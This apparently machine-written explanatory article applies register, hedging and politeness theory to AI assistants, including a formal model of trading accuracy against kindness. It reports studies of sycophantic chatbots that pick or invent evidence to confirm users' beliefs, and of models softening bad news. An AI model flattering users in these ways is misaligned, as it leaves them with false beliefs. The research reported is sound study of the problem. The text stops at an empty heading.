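# Register, politeness and hedging in AI assistants' explanations

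## Register, politeness and hedging: the terms and the theory

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can usually give the same correct answer in many wordings. They can use technical or everyday words, state a point flatly or qualify it with "probably" or "it seems", and contradict the user bluntly or express sympathy first. Linguists study these choices as register, hedging and politeness, and most of their theory is decades older than the assistants. The practical question is how these choices affect whether people understand an answer, rely on it to the right degree, or resent it.

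Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics will clear up my cold, right?" They won't. The US public health agency's leaflet *Preventing and Managing the Common Cold* (CDC, 2026) says that viruses cause colds, antibiotics do not work against them, and a cold gets better on its own. The mistake can do harm because antibiotics' side effects range from mild rashes to severe allergic reactions and drug-resistant infections. It is also common. Only half of the respondents to a Eurobarometer survey, part of the EU's regular opinion polling, knew that antibiotics are ineffective against viruses (Euronews, 2023).

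An assistant could correct the user in any of these ways:

- Technical and blunt: "No. The common cold is a viral infection of the upper respiratory tract, and antibacterial agents have no efficacy against viral pathogens."
- Plain and blunt: "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses."
- Hedged: "Antibiotics probably won't help much, I think, since viruses seem to cause most colds and antibiotics don't generally work on viruses."
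- Warm: "Colds are miserable, and it's natural to want something that will clear yours up. Antibiotics won't do that, though. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. I hope you feel better soon."

The technical and plain answers make the same claims equally bluntly and differ only in vocabulary and sentence structure. The hedged answer keeps the everyday words but weakens nearly every claim. The warm answer keeps the claims at full strength and adds sympathy. It is also longer than the plain answer (34 words against 10), so an experiment that compared only those two could not separate the effects of warmth and length.

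### Register

Register is the vocabulary, grammar and formality that suit a situation, such as a textbook or a chat. The term came into general use in the 1960s, when a group of linguists wanted to distinguish variation due to the speaker from variation due to the purpose of the language. One of them, Michael Halliday, defined a register in 1978 as "the configuration of semantic resources" that people in a culture typically associate with a type of situation (cited in *Progress and tensions in modelling register as a semantic configuration*). He described situations by their field (the activity and its subject), their tenor (the participants and their relationship) and their mode (spoken or written, prepared or spontaneous). In the antibiotics question, the field is home medicine, the tenor is that of a layperson consulting an expert source, and the mode is typed and unrehearsed. Halliday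 also thought of "a register" as a convenient fiction, since language varies continuously along many dimensions. "Technical" and "plain" are therefore regions on a scale, and two researchers who use those labels may draw the line between them in different places.

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad set out a procedure for analysing register. The analyst describes a situation, finds the words and structures that are frequent across many texts from it, and then works out why those features suit it. For example, people in conversation address each other directly and talk about their own lives, so "I", "you" and questions are common. "Ok, see ya later" is a normal way to end a conversation but an almost inconceivable way to end a textbook. They distinguish register from dialect, which belongs to a group of speakers, and from style, which reflects the taste of an author or period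 and serves no particular function.

This procedure is awkward to apply to an AI assistant. The user types as if to a person, which calls for conversational grammar, but often wants the kind of information found in a leaflet or a textbook, which calls for exact terms and connected explanation. No single established register meets both needs. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether a technical or a plain answer serves a given reader better, so this has to be tested.

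Register is separate from politeness. A consultant can be polite or rude in either Latin terminology or plain words. Register is also separate from accuracy, since the technical and plain answers about antibiotics are true under the same conditions. Simplifying can introduce errors. "Antibiotics don't work on germs" is plainer still, but it is false because bacteria are germs too. The error comes from choosing the wrong word rather than a plain one, since "viruses" is also plain and would have been correct.

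### Hedges and their two uses

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "possibly" or "I think". The linguist Ken Hyland, who studied hedges in academic prose, defines them in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) as expressions that show either a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. The two halves of the definition correspond to two uses. An uncertainty hedge expresses real doubt, as when a biologist writes "X may cause Y" because nobody yet knows whether it does. A tact hedge softens a message that the speaker believes. *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse* (Wilamová, 2005) describes this second use, in which speakers soften a refusal, a disagreement or a criticism to avoid conflict.

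All the hedges in the hedged antibiotics answer can only be tact, because there is no serious doubt that antibiotics fail against cold viruses. The real doubt is about the diagnosis, since the user may not have a cold. CDC warns that it can be difficult or even impossible to tell a cold from flu by symptoms alone, and advises people to see a professional if their symptoms last more than ten days without improvement. "If it is a cold, antibiotics won't help" expresses this doubt about the diagnosis. "Antibiotics probably won't help" instead implies doubt about whether antibiotics work on colds, and a reader who takes it literally will come away with a less accurate belief than the plain answer would have given. Forecasters would call the hedged answer poorly calibrated, because the confidence it expresses does not match how often such an answer is right.

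Hyland describes a further motive that doesn't fit neatly into either use. Academic writers hedge to protect their reputations in case a claim turns out to be wrong. A company whose assistant gives health advice has an obvious similar motive, and a phrase hedged for that reason reflects the company's exposure more than the evidence. The same word can serve all these purposes at once. Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to identify a single motive for a hedge, and experiments have found that readers do confuse doubt with tact.

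The normal amount of hedging depends on the register. In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, Hyland counted an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, ranging from 8.2 in electrical engineering to 20.0 in marketing. In a comparison across three disciplines, research articles had almost three times as many hedges as university textbooks. This is probably because article writers have to persuade experts who might reject a new claim, while textbook writers mostly arrange what the field already accepts. The claim about antibiotics is textbook material, so by convention it would appear in a textbook without a hedge, and few readers would find the flat statement arrogant.

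### Face

People sometimes soften a message even when they believe it and the listener needs it. The usual explanation starts with the sociologist Erving Goffman's essay "On Face-Work", first published in 1955. Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defines face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the stance others think he has taken in an encounter. Face is thus a public self-image that a person wants others to respect. It depends on other people's cooperation, and Goffman describes it as "only on loan" from society.

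People lose face when information comes out that they cannot reconcile with the image they have been presenting. In the antibiotics question, just adding "right?" presents the user as someone who already knows how this works and wants a quick confirmation, so any truthful answer upsets that image.

Goffman says two rules keep such upsets rare. The rule of self-respect makes people guard their own face, and the rule of considerateness makes them guard everyone else's. Together they produce a "working" acceptance, in which participants outwardly accept judgments they do not really share. For an assistant, considerateness conflicts with accuracy when the user is wrong, since the easiest way to protect the user's face would be to agree. Goffman does allow open disagreement, as long as each party conducts it in a way that shows respect for the other. He also treats face as a condition of interaction,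 which limits how people pursue whatever they came to the encounter to do.

### Brown and Levinson's theory

The anthropological linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built the most influential theory of politeness on this idea. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, a book whose core dates from 1978, compared Tamil in south India, Tzeltal among Mayan communities in Mexico, and the English of Britain and the United States, and found close parallels in how speakers of these unrelated languages phrase things politely. They explained the parallels by two wants that they took to be universal. Positive face is the wish to be approved of and thought competent. Negative face is the wish to act freely and not be imposed upon. ("Negative" implies nothing bad here; it refers to freedom from interference.)

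A face-threatening act is an utterance, such as a correction or an order, that by its nature goes against one of these wishes. A speaker considering one must choose whether to perform it, whether to do so openly or by hinting, and, if openly, whether to soften it. A chart in the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) shows how these choices lead to five strategies.

| Strategy | What the speaker does | A reply to the antibiotics question |
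|---|---|---|
| Bald, on record | States the point with no softening | The plain and blunt answer, or the technical one |
| Positive politeness | States the point and shows approval or closeness | The warm answer |
| Negative politeness | States the point and reduces the imposition, by hedges, indirectness or apology | The hedged answer |
| Off record | Hints, and leaves the listener to draw the conclusion | "Doctors prescribe antibiotics for bacterial infections." |
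| Silence | Does not perform the act | "Rest and plenty of fluids will help you feel better." |

The greater the threat to face, the further down this list a speaker should go. Hints protect face, but they work only if the listener can complete the inference, which a person who believes that antibiotics cure colds may find hard. The reply in the last row is true, kind and useful, but it leaves the false belief in place. Brown and Levinson describe the speaker as weighing the wish to convey the content, the wish to be efficient and the wish to preserve the listener's face. Psychologists have since formalized this trade-off as a utility model of polite speech.

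The theory also allows that bluntness is not always rude. Speakers drop the softening when a matter is urgent ("Watch out!"), when efficiency matters more than feelings, or when the message clearly benefits the listener ("Your headlights are on!"). The antibiotics correction could belong in this last group, since the user asked a question and the answer spares them a useless drug.

To say how serious a threat is, the theory adds three quantities. In the notation that Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, reproduce, the weight of a face-threatening act x is

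W(x) = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R(x)

where S is the speaker and H the hearer. D is the social distance between them, P is the power that the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the culture takes that kind of act to be. The power term has a cynical precedent in Goffman, who passes on the remark of a British civil servant that nobody need regard a junior clerk's feelings when removing him from his post, whereas a Permanent Secretary's feelings are "a principal element in the situation".

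Invented numbers from 1 to 5 for each quantity show how the formula works. The assistant is a stranger, so D is 4. The user is a customer who can leave at any moment, so P is also 4. Correcting a small factual slip is a minor matter, so R is 1 and W is 9. If the user instead regards the assistant as something like a doctor, whose judgment they came to get, P falls to 1 and W to 6. The formula now permits a blunter answer, although the mistake and the user are the same. If the user has already started on a relative's leftover tablets, the correction also implies some blame, so R might rise to 4, adding 3 to W in either case. The formula ranks situations but does not set the value of W at which a speaker should change strategy, so two people can accept the theory and still disagree about how an assistant should word this answer.

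### Why an explanation can offend

An explanation usually contains several face-threatening acts. A correction threatens positive face because it implies that the other person was wrong. Advice threatens negative face because it pressures someone to do something or not do it, even when they would have chosen the same thing themselves. Reactance is psychologists' term for the anger and resistance people feel when they think their freedom to choose is threatened. The plain answer about antibiotics contains no explicit advice, but most readers will infer "so don't take them".

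Register and politeness are different, but a choice of register can still threaten face when it misjudges what the reader knows. If the assistant explains what a virus is and how it differs from a bacterium, it implies that the user did not know. A ten-year-old may be grateful for this, but a nurse may find it insulting. A technical answer carries the opposite risk, since a reader who has to look up "efficacy" and "pathogens" may be embarrassed at not knowing them.

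Hyland argues that categorical assertions are inherently face-threatening because they leave no room for dialogue and put the reader in a passive role. The argument fits the academic writing it was made about, where readers are peers whose agreement decides whether a claim stands. It applies only weakly to someone asking an AI assistant about a cold, who has no such role to lose and may just want an answer.

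Softening can also offend. Compliments and offers are among the acts that threaten negative face, because a compliment passes an uninvited judgment and an offer can leave the other person feeling obliged. "It's natural to want something that will clear yours up" may comfort one user but make another wonder why a program is commenting on their wishes.

### Objections to the theory

Critics have mostly attacked the theory's claim to universality. Gu and Mao, writing on Chinese, and Wierzbicka, writing on Polish, argued that the division into positive and negative face does not fit those societies, and others have complained that the theory mistakes Western individualism for human nature. Japanese honorifics are a standard counterexample, because speakers use them to mark relationships even when nothing they say threatens anyone's face. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization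 of Politeness*, discusses this contrast between politeness as a strategy and politeness as social indexing, which marks people's relative social positions. She suggests that critics and defenders disagree partly because "politeness" refers both to everyday good manners and to a theoretical construct. Separating the two meanings may resolve some of the disagreement, but the ranking of strategies could still differ from one culture to another. Results from English speakers are therefore weak grounds for choosing an assistant's manner in Japanese or Polish.

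A related objection is that politeness does more than repair threats. People also greet, thank, joke and sympathise to build a relationship when there is no damage to limit. In *Politeness and impoliteness*, a review of forty years of this work, Penelope Brown (2017) reports a shift towards treating politeness and impoliteness as processes that people negotiate in particular interactions and cultures. On this view, a sentence has no fixed degree of politeness, because so much depends on what came before it and how the listener takes it. An experiment that shows participants a single reply and asks how polite it is may therefore not measure what a user feels in the twentieth exchange of a long conversation.

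The formula is difficult to apply to a machine because it is unclear what distance from a program, or power over one, would mean. Lumer and Buschmeier tried to measure both. They recruited German speakers online and analysed the answers of 88. Half rated relationships between two people and half rated relationships between a person and a robot, in roles such as colleague, assistant or parking inspector. Overall, participants gave humans more power over a robot than over another human, and more distance from it. The public roles were exceptions. Participants rated a robot parking inspector much the same as a human one, giving the person facing it little power.

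The formula implies that a robot assistant ought to be more polite than a human one, because more distance and more power for the user both increase the weight of a threat. This conclusion is tentative because the participants were judging fictional relationships from outside, and the study predates the wide use of chat assistants. The researchers also checked each quantity with a second question, one about equal status and one about "social distance", but dropped both because the answers did not agree with those to the main questions. They interpreted the greater distance as a sign that people see robots as serving a task rather than as social partners. If so, distance from a machine could make bluntness more acceptable, which is the opposite of what the formula implies.

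A user may also have little face at stake in a private chat with an assistant. On Goffman's account, people fear losing face partly because of how others will treat them afterwards. When an assistant corrects a user in private, no other person sees it. The correction can still hurt the user's self-image, but it probably won't affect their reputation.

The main reply to these doubts is that people often respond to computers as social actors, whether or not it makes sense to. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued this in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), one of the works Lumer and Buschmeier cite for the observation that people are polite to artificial agents even though the agents have no social sensibility. If users apply social rules to machines without reflection, a blunt machine can offend them even though it has no real standing to insult them. The evidence that Lumer and Buschmeier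 review only partly supports this. In several studies, politeness from robots and other agents made people like them more, find them more persuasive, comply with them more or help them more readily. In others, people found the same strategies inappropriate. One explanation is that the rules of human conversation do not transfer automatically to machines, and that the machine's role matters. For example, people may expect more social language from a caregiver robot than from one at a check-in counter. The theory can therefore suggest hypotheses about AI assistants, but they still need to be tested.

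### Understanding, reliance and resentment

Researchers running any such test have to specify what they are measuring, because wording could affect three different things. The first is understanding, or whether readers can use the point after reading it. A researcher could test this by asking the antibiotics user a day later whether antibiotics would help with flu, which is also viral. Someone who had only memorised "not for colds" might get this wrong.

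Trust is a user's belief that the assistant is competent and honest, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is acting on the answer. It is appropriate when people follow right answers and reject wrong ones, so a study with only correct answers cannot show whether a wording improves judgment or just makes people more likely to follow any answer. Resentment includes irritation, reactance and the decision to stop using the assistant or to ignore sound advice because of how it came across.

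Many studies ask instead how much people liked a reply. Liking may be related to all three outcomes, but it measures none of them fully. A reader can enjoy the warm answer and remember only that the assistant was nice. "Yes, they should sort you out. Feel better soon!" might well please the user more than any of the four corrections, but it is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A low rating is just as ambiguous. It may reflect boredom rather than anger, and a user who dislikes the blunt answer may still cancel the appointment they had planned to use to ask for a prescription. Some of the robot studies measured compliance, but this is not the same as appropriate reliance, because it includes following bad advice as well as good. Goffman's working acceptance suggests a reason to distrust pleasant reactions in general, since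 a user can type "ok, thanks" and still believe that antibiotics will help.

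## A formal model of the trade between accuracy and kindness

*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that predicts the words a speaker will choose, whereas Brown and Levinson's formula only estimates how serious a threat to face is. The model scores each phrase on how informative it is, how good it makes the listener feel and how it reflects on the speaker, then converts the scores into the probability that the speaker will choose it. Other researchers have since fitted the model to the answers of AI models, so the same few parameters can describe both human and AI choices.

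The model covers a narrow situation in which someone has made something, such as a poem or a cake, and asks a knowledgeable acquaintance how good it is. The acquaintance has an opinion but may not want to state it.

### Speakers and listeners who reason about each other

The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers choose words by working out how a listener will interpret them, and listeners interpret words by working out why a speaker chose them. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain that this regress needs a starting point. The framework supplies one in the form of an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who believes exactly what the words mean:

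L₀(s | w) ∝ ⟦w⟧(s) · P(s)

Here s is the state of the world (the rating the speaker privately gives the cake) and w is the phrase. P(s) is how likely the listener thought rating s was before hearing the phrase, and ⟦w⟧(s) is how true the phrase is of that rating. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

The first speaker, S₁, imagines talking to this literal listener and has two goals. Informational utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener ends up giving to the truth. It is zero if the listener becomes certain of the truth, and it falls further below zero the less likely the truth seems to them. Social utility is the average value, to the listener, of the ratings they now think possible. It takes no account of the real rating, so "amazing" is equally kind about a good cake and a terrible one. A weight φ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

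U₁(w; s, φ) = φ · ln L₀(s | w) + (1 − φ) · E[V(s)] − C(w)

V(s) is the value of a rating to the listener, E[V(s)] is its average under the literal listener's beliefs, and C(w) is a small penalty for longer phrases. The speaker chooses each phrase with probability proportional to exp(α · U₁). When α is large, the speaker nearly always picks the highest-scoring phrase, and smaller values make the choice more random.

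The pragmatic listener, L₁, knows that speakers can be kind as well as honest. On hearing a phrase, this listener estimates the rating and the speaker's φ together, which amounts to asking "Was that just politeness?":

L₁(s, φ | w) ∝ S₁(w | s, φ) · P(s) · P(φ)

The second speaker, S₂, is the one whose choices the model is meant to predict. This speaker anticipates the pragmatic listener's suspicions, and so acquires a third goal, which Yoon and colleagues call presentational utility. It is high when the listener is likely to credit the speaker with the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for:

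U₂(w; s) = ωinf · ln L₁(s | w) + ωsoc · E[V(s)] + ωpres · ln L₁(φ | w) − C(w)

The average is now over the pragmatic listener's beliefs, and the three ω weights add up to 1. The meaning of φ also changes, from the first speaker's actual balance between two goals to the balance that the second speaker wants to project. In politeness theory's terms, the presentational goal protects the speaker's face, while the social goal protects the listener's.

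### A worked example

This illustrative example is much simpler than the published model. A cake can deserve 1, 2 or 3 stars, all equally likely beforehand, and each rating's value to the baker equals its number of stars. "Bad" is true of 1 star, "wasn't amazing" of 1 or 2, and "amazing" of 3. The example ignores the effort of saying each phrase. The speaker thinks the cake deserves 1 star.

| Phrase | What a literal listener believes | Informational utility | Social utility | First speaker's score |
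|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 1 star | ln 1 = 0 | 1 | 1 − φ |
| "Wasn't amazing" | 1 or 2 stars, equally likely | ln ½ = −0.693 | 1.5 | −0.693φ + 1.5(1 − φ) |
| "Amazing" | 3 stars | ln 0 = −∞ | 3 | −∞, unless φ = 0 |

A speaker who cares mostly about information, with φ at 0.8, gives "bad" a score of 0.2 and "wasn't amazing" a score of −0.25. With φ at 0.2, the scores are 0.8 and 1.06. The two scores are equal when φ is about 0.42, and below that the speaker prefers the vaguer phrase. The switch is gradual unless α is large. At φ = 0.3, a speaker choosing between these two phrases says "wasn't amazing" 54% of the time when α is 1 and 81% when α is 10.

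This speaker never lies, because a phrase that rules out the truth has an infinitely bad score. Yoon and colleagues allowed for lies by giving words fuzzy meanings, taken from the judgments of 51 people. Lies also become possible in the illustration if the literal listener thinks there is a 1% chance that "amazing" refers to a 1-star cake, and otherwise takes it to mean 3 stars. A speaker with φ below about 0.27 would then tell a white lie, one with φ between 0.27 and 0.42 would be vague, and one with φ above 0.42 would be blunt.

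### What the listener loses

The baker would have learned the exact rating from "bad". "Wasn't amazing" leaves a literal listener with two equally likely ratings, so it conveys one bit less, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. That could matter if the baker is deciding whether to enter the cake in a competition.

A more sophisticated listener can end up further from the truth. Suppose the baker thinks every φ from 0 to 1 is equally likely and expects speakers to always choose their best-scoring phrase. If the cake deserved 2 stars, any speaker would say "wasn't amazing", because no other phrase is true. If it deserved 1 star, only the 42% of speakers with φ below 0.42 would say it. The baker should therefore put the chance of 1 star at 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or about 30%.

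| What the baker assumes about the speaker | Belief on hearing "wasn't amazing" |
|---|---|
| Cares only about information (φ = 1) | 2 stars for certain |
| Could have any φ | 30% for 1 star, 70% for 2 stars |
| Leans towards kindness (φ below 0.42) | 50% for each |

The baker who expects complete frankness is misled the most, because "if it were bad, they would have said so" is a safe inference only when the speaker is frank rather than kind. How much a softened phrase misleads therefore depends partly on whether the listener recognises the softening.

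Such mistakes can build up over a conversation. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a user tells a chatbot what they believe and receives evidence chosen to fit that belief. A user who reasons perfectly but assumes the evidence is unbiased grows steadily more certain without getting closer to the truth. In its sycophantic mode, the chatbot in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) says whatever, true or false, will most strengthen whichever opinion the user has just expressed. Selecting or inventing evidence, as these chatbots do, is worse than softening a verdict, but the user goes wrong for the same reason as the baker.

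### Why wanting to look kind and honest leads to indirect speech

The first speaker is already vague in the worked example, but the model needs a second one to represent what a speaker signals by being vague. According to Yoon and colleagues, a speaker who cannot be both truthful and kind about a bad poem can still signal that they care about both, and indirect phrases do this best.

In the example, a baker who hears "bad" can rule out every φ below 0.42, because no speaker who leaned that far towards kindness would have said it. A speaker who wants to project a φ of 0.3 therefore can't use "bad". "Wasn't amazing" raises the baker's estimated chance that φ is below 0.42 from 42% to 59%, while leaving higher, more honest values possible.

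The full model includes more phrases and allows the speaker to lie, and its predictions depend on which image the speaker wants to project. Extravagant praise works best for a speaker who wants to look purely kind, and harsh, direct criticism ("it was terrible") for one who wants to look purely informative, because a listener could not attribute it to kindness. Yoon and colleagues point out that someone who wants to seem informative should be more negative than someone who simply is informative, and they speculate that a group of such people could become excessively critical. Only a speaker who wants to project a mixture prefers phrases such as "it wasn't terrible", which are too vague for someone who cares only about informing and too faint for someone who cares only about pleasing.

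The worked example hides a complication. "Wasn't amazing" is literally true of a 1-star cake, but "It wasn't terrible" is literally false, or close to it, when said of a poem that deserves the lowest rating. Listeners can partly correct for this because they suspect that the phrase is a courtesy and lower their estimate, but the indirect answer still depends on their doing so.

### The experiment with people

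Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people recruited online in the United States, after preregistering their hypotheses and analyses. Each participant read 12 scenarios, such as one in which Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. The scenario gave Ann's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to give accurate and informative feedback, to make Bob feel good, or both. It did not mention how Ann might want to appear. Participants chose what Ann would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

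When the poem was bad and Ann had both goals, participants chose more negated phrases than when she had either goal alone. They mostly looked for a phrase that partly served both goals, rather than one that fully served a single goal.

The researchers then compared the full model with versions that lacked one or two of the three utilities. Information alone explained 83% of the variance in people's choices, information plus kindness 92%, information plus self-presentation 96%, and all three 97%. The last differences are small, and these percentages are easily inflated here because people almost never chose some phrases. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for unnecessary flexibility, favoured the full version over the next best by a factor of at least 50,000. The full version was also the only one to reproduce people's strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when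 Ann had both goals and the poem deserved zero hearts.

The best-fitting weights for the full model were:

| Ann's goal | Information (ωinf) | Kindness (ωsoc) | Self-presentation (ωpres) | Projected balance (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

A φ of 1 would mean that the speaker wanted to look purely informative, so even the informing speakers projected an almost even mixture of informativeness and kindness. The kind speakers and those with both goals projected nearly the same image, and differed mainly in how much weight they put on Bob's feelings. Self-presentation has the largest weight in every row, which Yoon and colleagues take as a sign that managing the listener's impression of the speaker was integral to the task. Oddly, that weight is largest for speakers whose only stated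 goal was to inform. Perhaps people worry most about their image when they have to be frank, but the presentational term may also be fitting patterns that the other two terms cannot capture.

Yoon and colleagues started from the goals in Brown and Levinson's theory, but found that those goals did not adequately describe the data from earlier versions of the experiment. They report that they could see this only because they had written the theory as equations.

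### Fitting the model to AI models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave the same scenarios to AI models as multiple-choice questions. They replaced the hearts with a scale of 1 to 5 stars, which they thought would be more familiar to the models from online reviews. They also dropped the penalty for longer phrases, since every option takes the same effort to pick. They separately asked each model whether each phrase was true of each rating, so that the literal meanings came from the model under test. They then found the weights that best reproduced each model's answers.

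Three of the commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o, answered without reasoning, meaning without first generating text to work through the question. The other three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, used low or medium reasoning effort. The developers have since released several generations of models, so these six are now mostly of historical interest.

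Instructions had large effects in all three model families. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told a model to be accurate rather than make someone feel good, its weight on information rose and its projected φ rose sharply. The reverse instruction lowered both and raised the weight on self-presentation. An instruction to do both produced a more balanced φ than the models' default, which was weighted heavily towards information. The models responded to these instructions much more strongly than people had to the same goals. The models' weights on information varied across the goals in the same pattern as people's, but their weights on kindness and self-presentation did not.

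By default, the reasoning models projected a φ about 0.2 higher than the other models, so they appeared to put more weight on information. The Claude and OpenAI reasoning models also put more actual weight on it, while the Gemini models showed no significant difference in any of the three ω weights. However, each comparison between no reasoning and low reasoning used two different models, which may also have differed in training data, size and much else. The comparisons between low and medium effort used the same model, and the difference in φ was not significant. The study therefore does not establish that reasoning itself makes a model blunter.

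Murthy and colleagues also proposed that sycophancy could be recognised from the weights. A sycophantic speaker would project kindness (low φ) and care a great deal about projecting it (high ωpres), but give little weight to either informing the listener or making them feel good. All three model families moved to this pattern when instructed to make someone feel good rather than inform them, and the shift was sharpest between no reasoning and low reasoning. This is weak support for a diagnostic test, because the researchers had in effect asked for flattery. A better test would look for the pattern in models trained to be sycophantic, as the researchers suggest, and also check that it is absent from models that are merely tactful.

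### Eight training runs

Commercial developers do not publish enough about their training to show where such weights come from, so Murthy and colleagues also trained open models. They did eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets and two training algorithms. One dataset, UltraFeedback, is synthetic and rewards truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, records human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The algorithms were DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and PPO, which learns from the scores of a separate reward model.

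As expected, UltraFeedback led to more weight on information, and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness. But the starting model seemed to matter more. Qwen put more weight on information and less on self-presentation than Llama whichever feedback it received, and training on the same data did not make the two converge. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The training algorithm made little difference except to φ. PPO brought φ to about 0.7 in all four of its runs, while DPO brought it almost to 1 in Qwen and left Llama more balanced.

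This would mean that developers can shift an assistant's manner by collecting kinder or franker feedback, but may not override what the starting model already does. The experiment leaves some doubt about that. Each run used its feedback data only once, so longer training might have had a larger effect. The reward model used for PPO had been trained partly on both feedback sets, which could have blurred the difference between them. Qwen and Llama had also already been through their developers' instruction training, so the persistent differences between them need not come from their pretraining text.

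### Limits of the model

People giving feedback have far more than eight phrases to choose from. They can praise one part and criticise another, or say that poems are hard to write. In Zhao and Hawkins's *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, both people and AI models used such tactics when allowed to write freely. The choice of alternatives also affects the results, because a listener infers what a phrase means partly from what the speaker could have said instead. Scontras and colleagues call choosing these alternatives an open problem. Murthy and colleagues had AI models generate their own, but the smaller models could not produce a set covering the whole range from bad to good.

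A more serious limit when applying the model to AI assistants is that a speaker in the model can be kind only by making the listener believe that things are better than they are. When the news is bad, kindness therefore reduces accuracy by definition. The warm answer about antibiotics is kind because it expresses sympathy, which doesn't make it less accurate. The model has no term for sympathy, so it cannot predict whether training an assistant to be warmer will make it less accurate. Other researchers have tested this directly.

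Factual explanations also differ from verdicts on cakes and poems. Ann knows what she thinks of Bob's poem, so she doesn't need to hedge out of uncertainty, but an assistant may be unsure of a fact. Scontras and colleagues describe extensions of the framework for speakers with incomplete knowledge, but the politeness model does not include them. The user who asks about antibiotics already holds a belief, whereas Bob has no idea how good his poem was. Bob clearly prefers three hearts to none, but it is less clear what the antibiotics user would value, since a pleasing "yes" would lead to a wasted course of tablets. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that counting such future consequences could explain why being informative is often kind.

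The model has also done less well on other kinds of wording. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to how British and American participants understood phrases such as "quite helpful" and "very helpful". The British participants read "quite" as weaker than the Americans did, and "very" as stronger. Differences in literal meaning and in the penalty for adding a word helped explain the results, but removing the kindness term left the fit almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that their politeness ratings also reflected sarcasm and exaggeration, so this is not strong evidence that politeness is irrelevant. It does show that the kindness term, though essential for modelling verdicts on poems, can be almost useless for a related problem.

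Finally, the fitted weights are the numbers that best reproduce a set of choices if the equations are right, and they are not evidence of motives. They change when the equations do. For speakers with the kind goal, φ is 0.37 in the full model of Yoon and colleagues but 0.04 in the version without the kindness term, fitted to the same data. *How to handle the truth* (Carcassi and Franke, 2023) proposes a different model in which indirectness comes from only two goals, being truthful enough and being kind, with no separate wish to look good. If the human data are consistent with both models, a high ωpres in Claude or Gemini cannot show that either is trying to impress anyone. Murthy and colleagues tested their fitted weights on held-out answers, and the average squared error was 0.03, against 0.06 for weights drawn at random. This supports the weights as a summary of how the AI models answered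 these multiple-choice questions, but other internal processes could have produced the same answers.

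## How AI assistants' politeness and grammar compare with people's

To test whether AI models are polite in the same way as people, Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, had eleven models choose among the eight phrases that Yoon and colleagues had offered people. Each model chose a phrase 30 times for each of 208 scenarios. Unlike the original scenarios, a quarter of these gave the speaker no goal.

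Zhao and Hawkins measured how closely models agreed with people mainly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if a model and people rank the phrases identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. GPT-4o scored 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 0.73, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.41. The smallest models stayed below 0.2 and often failed to do the task. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

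Llama 3.3 70B Instruct reproduced the main human habit by mostly choosing "wasn't terrible" when the performance deserved zero hearts and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind. But people's choices spread over several phrases, whereas a model usually gave the same one every time. Describing the speaker as a teacher from Boston or a critic from Chicago, for example, did not make the models' answers more varied.

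Zhao and Hawkins also report that models sometimes softened bad news even when the speaker's goal was to inform, in cases where people often chose "was bad". The strength of the evidence for this depends on the model and the statistic used. Pearson correlation, unlike Spearman, compares the actual proportions of each choice.

| Model | Spearman, told to be kind | Spearman, told to inform | Pearson, told to be kind | Pearson, told to inform |
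|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

When told to inform, the two Llama models ranked the phrases more as people do but got the proportions wrong. Either too much softening or repeating a single phrase would produce this pattern. GPT-4o showed no drop on either measure. With no goal stated, it also ranked the phrases almost exactly as it did when told to inform (0.99), which fits the information-heavy defaults that Murthy and colleagues found. This task therefore gives only weak evidence of a general tendency to over-soften.

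### When people and models write freely

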